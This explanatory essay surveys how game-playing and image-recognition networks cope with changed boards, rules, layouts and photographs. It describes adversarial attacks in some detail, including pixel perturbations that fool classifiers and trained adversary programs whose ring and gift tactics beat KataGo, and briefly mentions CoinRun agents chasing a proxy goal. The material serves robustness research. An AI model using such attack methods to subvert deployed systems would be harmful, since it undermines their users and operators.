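KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions of the program, includes one from December 2020 that trained only on boards up to 15 by 15. The page describes it as weak for a Go program on the standard 19 by 19 board, but possibly very strong by the standards of human amateurs.

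These are impressions, and they don't establish how much strength a program loses on an unfamiliar size. A hobbyist known as Friday9i later measured the loss. Friday9i trained a version of KataGo for large boards, starting from the official weights and running three home graphics cards for more than a year. About 85 percent of the training data came from the official project's games on ordinary sizes, and the other 15 percent came from new self-play games on boards of up to 50 by 50. Friday9i reported the results in March 2025 on the Go forum Life in 19x19, in the thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19* (2025).

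The Elo rating measures playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With the same amount of search on both sides, the large-board version led a standard KataGo network by about 25 points on 19 by 19, about 200 on 25 by 25 and about 600 on 29 by 29. In the 29 by 29 match, the large-board version won 395 games, drew 1 and lost 9.

Friday9i also described how the standard network's play worsens as the board grows. It plays strongly up to 25 by 25. As the board approaches 30 lines, it makes occasional errors, such as passing too early or playing pointless moves on the edge. Errors are frequent between 30 and 40 lines, and above 40 the network needs almost constant supervision because it blunders badly or fails to play at all. Oddly, it plays quite well on a 7 by 50 board. The large-board version sometimes miscounts the score on boards above 37 lines.

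The ordinary network carries its skill to boards it has never seen, but it plays them well below the level that a network of the same type can reach. It plays well at 25 by 25, whereas a program that had merely memorized positions on a 19 by 19 board would collapse at 21 by 21. But its skill does depend partly on board size, since a year of extra training added 600 points at 29 by 29. This weakness shows on any big board, while attackers have had to search for the rarer weaknesses on the standard board.

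Marcus's comparison with people remains nearly untested. A person can play on a 25 by 25 board without preparation, but few strong players do, and nobody seems to have measured how much strength they lose on it or staged a serious match there between a professional and KataGo. KataGo would very likely win such a match, since even Shin Jinseo needs a head start against it on the standard board. At 45 by 45, a patient amateur might beat KataGo, because its standard network may pass in the middle of the game.

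### Changed rules and changed goals

KataGo handles changed rules in much the same way as changed board sizes. Go's rule sets differ in the *komi* (the points the second player receives as compensation, typically 7.5), in whether players may capture their own stones, and in how strictly they forbid repeating an earlier position. AlphaGo Zero's inputs contained none of this, because its rules were always the same. Wu gave KataGo extra inputs for the komi and the rules in force, and varied both at random between self-play games. One network can therefore play well under several rule sets and with unusual komi.

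This answers Brooks's remark about changed rules, but only for changes the developer foresaw. KataGo has no input for a rule that lets stones capture diagonally, so someone would have to alter the program and retrain it to play that game.

In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used AlphaZero to study nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling, one in which pawns can move sideways and one in which players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each version, as it had for chess, Go and shogi. People would have needed years of play to find out which versions were interesting and which favored White too much.

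A program does not always have to be trained from scratch for a new goal, either. In *kill-all Go*, Black begins with a head start of, for example, 17 to 20 stones and tries to keep the whole board, while White wins if even one of its groups survives. According to KataGo's page of extra networks, a developer called hzyhhzy made a network for this game by further training an existing KataGo network, and released it in October 2024 with a modified version of the program. This is evidence against the claim about changed goals if "from scratch" is taken literally, though a person would only have needed to be told the new goal.

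A chess program is harder to move between board sizes than a Go program, because a chess move goes from one square to another and doesn't correspond to a single point on a grid. Tomas Rigaux and Hisashi Kashima of Kyoto University found a way around this in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024). Their program, AlphaGateau, treats the board as a network in which each square is a node and each possible move is a line from one node to another. It scores each line, so the number of scores changes with the board, from 455 on a 5 by 5 board to 1,858 on the full one. They trained it for a little over two days on a 5 by 5 version of chess, with one of each piece in the back row, and then tried it on a normal board.

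A chess program trained on a five-by-five board, which had never seen a normal chess position, reached a rating of 807 on the full board. The scale was set so that the test players averaged 1,000. After a couple of rounds of training on the full board, the program's rating rose to 1,181, and after a hundred rounds it reached 1,876. Before that further training, it seemed to undervalue a knight in one game, probably because knights are cramped and less useful on the small board.

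The saving was smaller than it may sound, because a network about half as big, trained on the full board from the start, did about as well with roughly the same computing time. Rigaux and Kashima also trained each network only once, so luck may have affected the figures. Their experiment does show that some skill at chess carries over to a different board, and that further training builds on it.

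Their introduction repeats the old claim that a Go model trained on the standard board cannot easily adapt to a 13 by 13 one without changes to its structure and retraining. That was a fair description of AlphaZero's design, but by then KataGo had been playing on both boards for five years.

Sometimes a program's builders change the rules to make a game easier for it, and critics ask for the original game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from video games. One is OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. The program at first played a much simplified version, which had only a small selection of the game's characters, for instance, and left out a powerful monster that teams usually fight over. Players complained on forums, and OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions, though not the one on characters. The program then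 lost to professionals at the game's biggest tournament of 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions. Over four days of games against the public, it won 99.4 percent of the competitive ones, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

The other example is DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat two professionals behind closed doors while it could see all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost the next match, in public, to one of the two. In both cases the critics' variant was closer to the game that people play, so asking for it was reasonable. The Dota critics were right for some months about most of the restrictions. The version with every character was not used in either the program's defeat or its win over OG.

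### Changed layouts in video games

The variant that skeptics cite most often comes from an arcade game. Since 2013 researchers have trained programs to play old Atari games from the images on the screen by *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error from the score. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a standard program of this type, A3C, on their own version of Breakout and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game, or 11.1 when it was given extra information about which objects were on the screen. Their own system, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4 in the same test. Marcus cited the result in another paper of January 2018, and it became a stock example of brittleness.

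The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Kansky and colleagues did not report how A3C scored on the ordinary version after training, so nobody can calculate how far its score fell when the paddle moved. A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, which is very little for this kind of learning. And their own system received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to interpret raw images.

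A year later, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) ran a cleaner test in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*. They trained A3C on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302. They then left the paddle, ball and bricks alone and changed only the picture, for example by adding a plain rectangle or some diagonal lines to the background. A person would ignore these changes, but the program scored 3, 0, 2 and 0 on the four altered versions.

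Gamrian and Goldberg then tried further training on the altered game. Even in the best cases this took as long as training a new program "from scratch", in Marcus's phrase, and sometimes it took longer, so the earlier training did not help and sometimes slowed learning.

As another remedy, they trained a second network to translate each image of the altered game back into the look of the original, and let the old program play from the translated images without further training in the game. It scored between 300 and 362. The program had therefore kept its skill at moving the paddle but had failed to interpret the altered images. The method worked less well on Road Fighter, a racing game whose later levels differ in road width as well as in looks, and the program needed more training there after the translation.

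The more common remedy is to vary the training. OpenAI's CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) are sets of games whose levels a computer generates in unlimited numbers. Programs trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of training levels rose into the thousands. KataGo's mixture of board sizes varies the training for Go in the same way. Varied training helps only with the features that vary. In CoinRun the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, programs often ran past it to the right-hand end, because nothing in their training had distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

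By 2025 the situation for Atari games had not changed much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took a new approach by making the games easier. If a program does worse when a game gets harder, the added difficulty may be the reason, but that can't explain a worse result on an easier game. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the simplified version stops all the cars. In Pong, a kind of table tennis, the simplified version freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is heading for the program's side.

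Every type of program tested did markedly worse over the whole set of variants. In Pong, one reason is that some programs had learned to tell where the ball was from the position of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball up and down. When the opponent stands still, they can no longer rely on that cue.

To set a human baseline, about 130 people each practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant for 15 more. They did better on 13 of the variants than on the original games, though many of those variants were much easier, and worse on two, most clearly on a Ms. Pac-Man maze with a new layout. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary neural-network programs, lost more than half its score on 10 of the same 15 variants, though its average over the variants still beat the human expert scores normally used for comparison. Programs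 that work from a list of objects held up better than those that see only the pixels, as in the Breakout test, but they also fell well short on most changes to how a game plays.

The gap between people and programs is real, but the study's design makes it look larger than it would in a random selection of changes. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variants partly because most programs did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the programs' weights were fixed. A fairer comparison would give both the same practice time, though programs that need millions of frames to learn would probably still do worse.

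Programs can learn to play the variants well with enough practice. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same collection of altered games, describes programs that trained directly on some of the variants and went from random play to human level or beyond. So the hard part for these programs was applying what they had learned in one version to another without training again. People do this without noticing, but the best method game programmers had found by 2025 was to include as many versions as possible in the training from the start.

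## Why do inputs chosen to cause failure still work?

Training a program on many versions of a game prepares it for the changes its builders thought of, but helps much less against someone who searches for the changes they missed. Skeptics have their strongest record on variants found this way, and the best-known example still works after several attempts to fix it.

The rules and the goal stay the same, and only the position or the picture is unusual. A high average score gives little protection, because an average weights each situation by how often it comes up, while an attacker can create the same rare situation every time. A program that misjudges one position in ten thousand will win nearly all its ordinary games but may lose every game to an opponent who knows how to reach that position.

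### Small changes to pixels

In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier (a network that names what a picture shows) mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Other networks often misclassified the altered pictures too, even when trained on different photographs. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published what became the standard example. A network labeled a photograph "panda" with 58 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99 percent confidence after they added a faint pattern.

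Goodfellow's explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most a tiny amount, ε. If the attacker raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, every change pushes the sum in the same direction. The sum moves by ε × n × m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 inputs, so the tiny changes add up to a large one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move the sum by roughly ε × √n × m, several hundred times less. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on one that looks perfect.

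The main defense is *adversarial training*. For each training picture, engineers calculate the small change that most increases the network's error, then train the network on the altered picture. Researchers have published many other defenses, but most failed once somebody designed an attack against them specifically. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part.

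The standard leaderboard, RobustBench, scores defended classifiers against a fixed set of strong attacks. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network gets about 95 percent of the original pictures right and none of the altered ones. In 2024, eleven years after Szegedy's report, a method called MeanSparse raised the record on altered pictures from 73.7 to 75.3 percent, which still left about a quarter of them misclassified. On ImageNet's larger photographs, where the attacker may change each value by only half as much, it reached 62.1 percent.

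A perfect score is probably out of reach. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network held the earlier record, estimated that accuracy would level off near 90 percent as networks and data grew further, which is about what people would score on the same pictures.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Image classifiers are not much better than people at their task, and a system far beyond human level might be harder to fool. KataGo is a good test of this because it is a much stronger Go player than any person, it learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

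Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats, and trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against it. A program in ordinary self-play predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's likely replies by running KataGo's network, which it could do for any position but without access to the weights. Since the adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, it first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and finally let KataGo search more and more deeply.

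Their first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, stones that are bound to die still count if they haven't been captured. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and the adversary needed only 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A Go player could fairly call this a technicality. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

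They trained again against the patched program, and the second adversary found a real weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a *liberty*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, or *cyclic group*, which the adversary surrounds. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

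The table shows how often this adversary beat unpatched KataGo. A *visit* is one step of the search, so the number of visits measures how much KataGo calculates before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The adversary used 600 visits. Deeper search helps KataGo, but far too slowly to be a practical defense. Training this adversary also took a lot of computing, about 14 percent of what had gone into KataGo.

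The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so its wins over KataGo can't be explained by greater overall strength.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even when he gave it a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Shin Jinseo, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start. Others have since beaten several other leading programs the same way, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The attack is therefore a general strategy that a person can adapt from one game to the next, and the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

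### Why a ring misleads the network

KataGo's developer, Wu, has a theory about the cause. A convolutional layer looks only at neighboring points, so information crosses the board step by step, which Wu compared to a game of telephone in a forum discussion of the attack. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network can pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total from the east is three and the next stone touches one more empty point, the total passed west becomes four. This gives the right answer on a chain with two ends. A ring has no end, so the total can keep going round and include the same liberties two or three times. The ring then appears to have plenty of liberties when it is about to be captured.

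Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited such positions to break the ring, leaving the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgment went away. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The values were fairly similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later KataGo networks, which had trained on rings, had changed in the same places.

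The last part of the explanation is that these positions are rare. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings come up in fewer than one game in a thousand, and noted that one in a top professional game usually makes the Go news. A faulty counting method that works in more than 99.9 percent of games barely hurts a program's results in training. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the main idea was right.

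### Three ways to defend a Go program

The obvious remedy is to train the program on more rings. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's volunteer-run training project began running 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and it later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The added training worked against the original attack. By May 2023, a new network beat the first ring adversary in 94.1 percent of games even without search.

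Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 version of the improved network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same against two later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
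| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The *gift attack* was new and involved no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. Here the rule blocks the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack fades when KataGo searches more deeply, but 512 visits is already well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. Training the attack took 6 percent as much computation as training the network it beat.

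In February 2024 Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. The next adversary built a bigger ring and still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough version of the same remedy. They trained KataGo against the adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's computing, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5 percent of KataGo's computing and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, though only 4 percent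 at 4,096.

Someone who tested KataGo with only this separate adversary might have concluded that it was safe at 4,096 visits, but another attack won 42 percent of games at sixteen times as many visits. An adversary's win rate shows only that a program is at least that easy to exploit, so a failed attack does not prove that a defense is sound. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. This also favored the attacker, because it limited how many attacks KataGo could practice against.

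Tseng and colleagues' last defense tested the telephone theory by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, in which each layer can pass information directly between any two points on the board. After the equivalent of 563 days of training on one graphics card, the program reached about the level of the top professionals when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of its three games against professionals. It still lost 78 percent of games to a retrained ring adversary when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5 percent of games against it when it searched 512.

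### Where the defenses stood in 2025 and 2026

A mixture of the two designs does better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with a ten-block network that included three transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues took the openings of 24 games in which the ring adversary had beaten KataGo, each with a ring already on the board, and played each opening 30 times against the adversary. The attack beat the convolutional network in 70.4 percent of the games and the mixed one in 23.9 percent. The mixed network was also stronger at ordinary Go. But the adversary had been trained against KataGo, and every defense so far has handled fixed attacks best. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network.

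In March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* reported Wu's view that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the problem remains unsolved. Rings differ in size, the number and kind of liberties, whether the group inside is alive, and how they interact with other groups. The number of combinations is enormous, and the network will still fail on some of them.

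KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. Its training site announced on August 25 that it had uploaded the first of the new networks to the main run, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them. The latest KataGo network with a published failure rate is the one from May 2024, so a skeptic who says the current program would lose to a new attack is making a forecast, though a well-founded one.

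### What causes the weakness?

These experiments suggest that local processing in convolutional networks, one of the three main explanations, is not the whole cause, since a pure transformer fails as well. It may still be part of the cause, because Ju and colleagues' mixed network did much better than the convolutional one, and because Wu's edited positions tie the error closely to the closed ring.

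Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself has opponents that share its blind spots and don't exploit them, so it may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails when they form a ring. KataGo's training has no guarantee like the one that protects poker programs in the two-player game. Wang's and Tseng's teams both suggest borrowing methods from poker and Stratego, or training against a varied population of opponents.

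Self-play is probably not necessary for the weakness, however. Ju and colleagues trained their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of the ring games. Strong human players hardly ever build large rings either. The networks that fell to the attack had learned in different ways, and some had different designs, but hardly any had seen many rings.

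That makes rarity the best-supported of the three explanations, and the large repair from a few tenths of a percent of extra positions supports it further. But rarity doesn't explain why the repair fails to carry over to new rings. After nine rounds of practice against rings, KataGo still lost to rings that, according to Tseng and colleagues, differ from the earlier ones in ways people find subtle. A person can tell a beginner at Go what to look out for, and the beginner will then cope with rings of every shape.

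### Shallow learning or an ordinary blind spot?

Gary Marcus takes the attack as proof that this kind of learning is shallow. On this reading, a player who understood what it means to surround a group would not lose one this way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and one of Wang's co-authors, similarly told the Financial Times in 2023 that people had been too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence.

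The evidence supports much of this. Liberties are central to Go, but after tens of millions of games KataGo still only approximated their count, and the approximation fails on a simple shape. Some variant claims fail because a little retraining removes the problem. Retraining KataGo has stopped particular attacks, but the weakness has remained in every published test so far. Claim (a), that this system fails, held for each KataGo network that researchers attacked up to May 2024. Claim (b), that the method needs a new idea, has not been refuted either.

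Those on the other side argue first that the flaw matters little in normal play. Large numbers of people, including professionals, used KataGo from 2019 onward, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness until a program found it. KataGo kept beating nearly everyone who did not know the trick. People also have blind spots, and Wu points out that rings cause trouble for human beginners. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and players learn to tell real eyes from false ones by checking the corners around them. This shortcut fails for some rings, so people who see such a group for the first time often think it is dead when it is alive.

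The contest was also lopsided because the adversary trained on games against a frozen opponent, which made the same mistake every time. No human player has had to face an opponent who could run a copy of their brain on any position and practice against it for months. Such an opponent would surely find a weakness. In the forum thread where Wu set out his theory, one participant compared the attack to preparing for a chess match by finding a flaw in an opponent's favorite opening, which is a normal way to win. But the same participant doubted that a generally weak player could exploit a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's play the way the adversary exploits KataGo's, because anyone able to use it would have to be a top grandmaster too.

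This doubt seems reasonable, and Pelrine's wins strengthen it, because he needed only game records and a strong amateur's skill. The attack also keeps working because KataGo's weights do not change between games. A person who lost a ring of stones once would watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo will lose the same way until someone retrains it. A program that could learn during a match might stop the attack after a few defeats. Tseng and colleagues list this kind of defense as still untried.

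## What happened when the test photographs were changed?

The people who beat KataGo had to search for positions where it failed, but critics of image classifiers often only had to take new photographs. Networks that did very well on the field's standard test did much worse on ordinary photographs from another source.

The standard test was ImageNet. Its makers collected photographs from the web, many of them from Flickr, and paid online workers to check what each one showed. The version most researchers use has about 1.3 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of pictures a network labels correctly on its first guess, and *top-5 accuracy* is the share for which the right answer is among its first five guesses.

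In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on ImageNet, compared with 5.1 percent for a person, and people began to say that machines had passed human level at recognizing objects. The human figure came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practiced on the categories and then labeled 1,500 test pictures. Many of his mistakes came from confusing similar animals, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. The network had matched him on that test, but the headlines made a broader claim about vision in general.

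Skeptics suspected that networks had learned patterns in how people took the photographs, as well as the objects in them. People usually photograph a television from the front, for instance, and seldom from the floor behind it. The training and test pictures shared these patterns, so relying on them did not lower a network's test score. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites experiments in which networks could still name an object's category after experimenters removed the object from the picture. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes a trial of ImageNet networks on pictures from a humanoid robot's cameras. Accuracy dropped, and the networks tended to fail when a person held the object farther from the robot, because objects mostly appear large in ImageNet's pictures.

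### Collecting ImageNet a second time

The mildest way to change a photograph test is to collect new photographs in the same way as the originals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), producing the set now known as ImageNetV2. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, mixed them with original ImageNet pictures, and showed them to paid workers in grids of 48. The workers marked every picture that showed a given category. The share of workers who mark a picture is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easy the picture is to recognize. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new pictures per category, matching the spread of selection frequencies among the originals.

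Every network did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 points. Top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent for the best network and from 56.5 to 44.0 percent for AlexNet, which set off the boom in 2012. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The obvious suspect was overuse of the test. For almost a decade researchers had tuned their networks by checking them against the same 50,000 pictures, so the scores might have reflected those pictures and little else. In that case the latest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

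new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and supported this with two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most often selected pictures per category, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three sets had correct labels. The first set's greater difficulty was still puzzling, because they had matched its selection frequencies to the original's.

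Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the likely reason and explained it with coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. To find matches for the trick coins, you flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time. About one in a thousand will pass, but it is still a fair coin. The Flickr candidates were on average harder to recognize than ImageNet's pictures, which had already been filtered. With only about ten workers per picture, some hard candidates got a high selection frequency by luck and were accepted as matches.

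Their simplified model illustrates the size of this effect. With *n* workers per picture, a share *n*/(*n* + *k*) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr, where *k* is larger when pictures differ less in difficulty. Their illustration uses *k* = 4. With ten workers per picture, 10/14, or 71 percent, of the set would then resemble ImageNet, and the other 29 percent would resemble unfiltered Flickr.

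Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from harder pictures, so ImageNetV2 is poor evidence that networks had memorized the test.

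### Odd angles, drawings and hard photographs

In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of photographs that deliberately show objects against varied backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in odd positions. Paid workers took the pictures with a phone app. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Its license forbids using it to tune a model. The best networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

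Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the test confused recognizing an object with choosing which object in a picture to label. ObjectNet's pictures often show several things, and a network that has to give one label may name the wrong one. When Borji cropped the pictures to the object in question, networks recovered a substantial part of the loss, but they still did far worse than on ImageNet. Odd angles alone also make objects harder to recognize. *Objaverse* (2022), which presented a large collection of three-dimensional computer models, rendered each object from 12 random directions. Networks did far worse on a random view than when a correct answer on any of the 12 views was enough.

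Four more sets have become standard:

- ImageNet-C takes ImageNet's own test pictures and adds blur, noise, fog and other damage, at five strengths.
- ImageNet-Sketch has only black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A has real photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong.

The last set exaggerates how badly ResNet-50 and similar networks do, because it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. But the photographs are unaltered and a person can recognize most of the objects, so the set is still a useful test for other kinds of networks.

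In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with one kind of distortion beat people at recognizing pictures with that distortion, but did very badly with other kinds. A network trained on pictures covered in black and white specks failed on pictures with ordinary grainy noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

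A better network usually does better on every set, so a higher score on ObjectNet may show only that the network is better in general. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, called *effective robustness*. They plotted many networks' accuracy on the original set against their accuracy on a shifted one and drew the trend. A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy the trend predicts from its score on the original.

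The best network Recht and colleagues tested, PNASNet, scored 82.9 percent on ImageNet. Their line predicts a score of 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8 percent on ImageNetV2. PNASNet scored 72.2, so its effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts, is only 0.4 points. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that most methods meant to increase robustness did not raise networks above the trend for natural photographs. The exception was training on much more varied data, and even that helped only a little.

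### What changed with CLIP

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures from the web by having them match thousands of pictures at a time with their accompanying text. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP picks the sentence that best fits the picture, so it does not need ImageNet's labeled training pictures.

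OpenAI compared the best version with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy there. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

On ImageNetV2, the trend line predicts 64.4 percent for both ResNet-101 and CLIP. ResNet-101 falls on the line, while CLIP scores 5.7 points above it, which is its effective robustness. PNASNet has a higher raw score than CLIP on that set, 72.2 percent, so raw scores can mislead about robustness. On the other sets, the difference between CLIP and ResNet-101 is so large that it is clear without this calculation.

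ObjectNet's 40-point gap had lasted little more than a year. A skeptic who said in 2019 that ImageNet classifiers would fail on photographs from odd angles was right, and the same classifiers still fail today. But it was wrong to take this as a limit on neural networks, because CLIP's picture network followed an existing design and OpenAI had changed mainly what the network learned from. Another result supports the original suspicion about habits. When OpenAI fitted CLIP's last layer to ImageNet's labeled pictures, CLIP's score on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but its average on the shifted sets fell slightly.

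Unlike earlier classifiers, CLIP learned from sentences instead of category labels and from a much wider range of pictures. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by training CLIP-style networks on several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr captions. These networks were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. They concluded that the variety of CLIP's training pictures caused most of its gain in robustness and that language contributed little or nothing directly. Captions still mattered in practice because they already accompany pictures on the web, and labeling 400 million pictures by hand would have been impractical.

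CLIP may have already seen the variants in training, since the web is full of sketches, cartoons and badly framed snapshots. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from a web collection the pictures most similar to the test sets and retrained CLIP on the rest. The retrained model did worse on some sets, but its overall performance stayed high. In a later experiment they trained CLIP only on natural photographs and tested it on drawings and other renditions, and a significant part of its advantage disappeared. So CLIP did well on drawings largely because it had trained on drawings, much as KataGo plays well on small boards because it trained on them. CLIP's results are good evidence against the claim that AI will fail on drawings, but weaker evidence against the claim that it cannot go beyond the kinds of picture it has seen.

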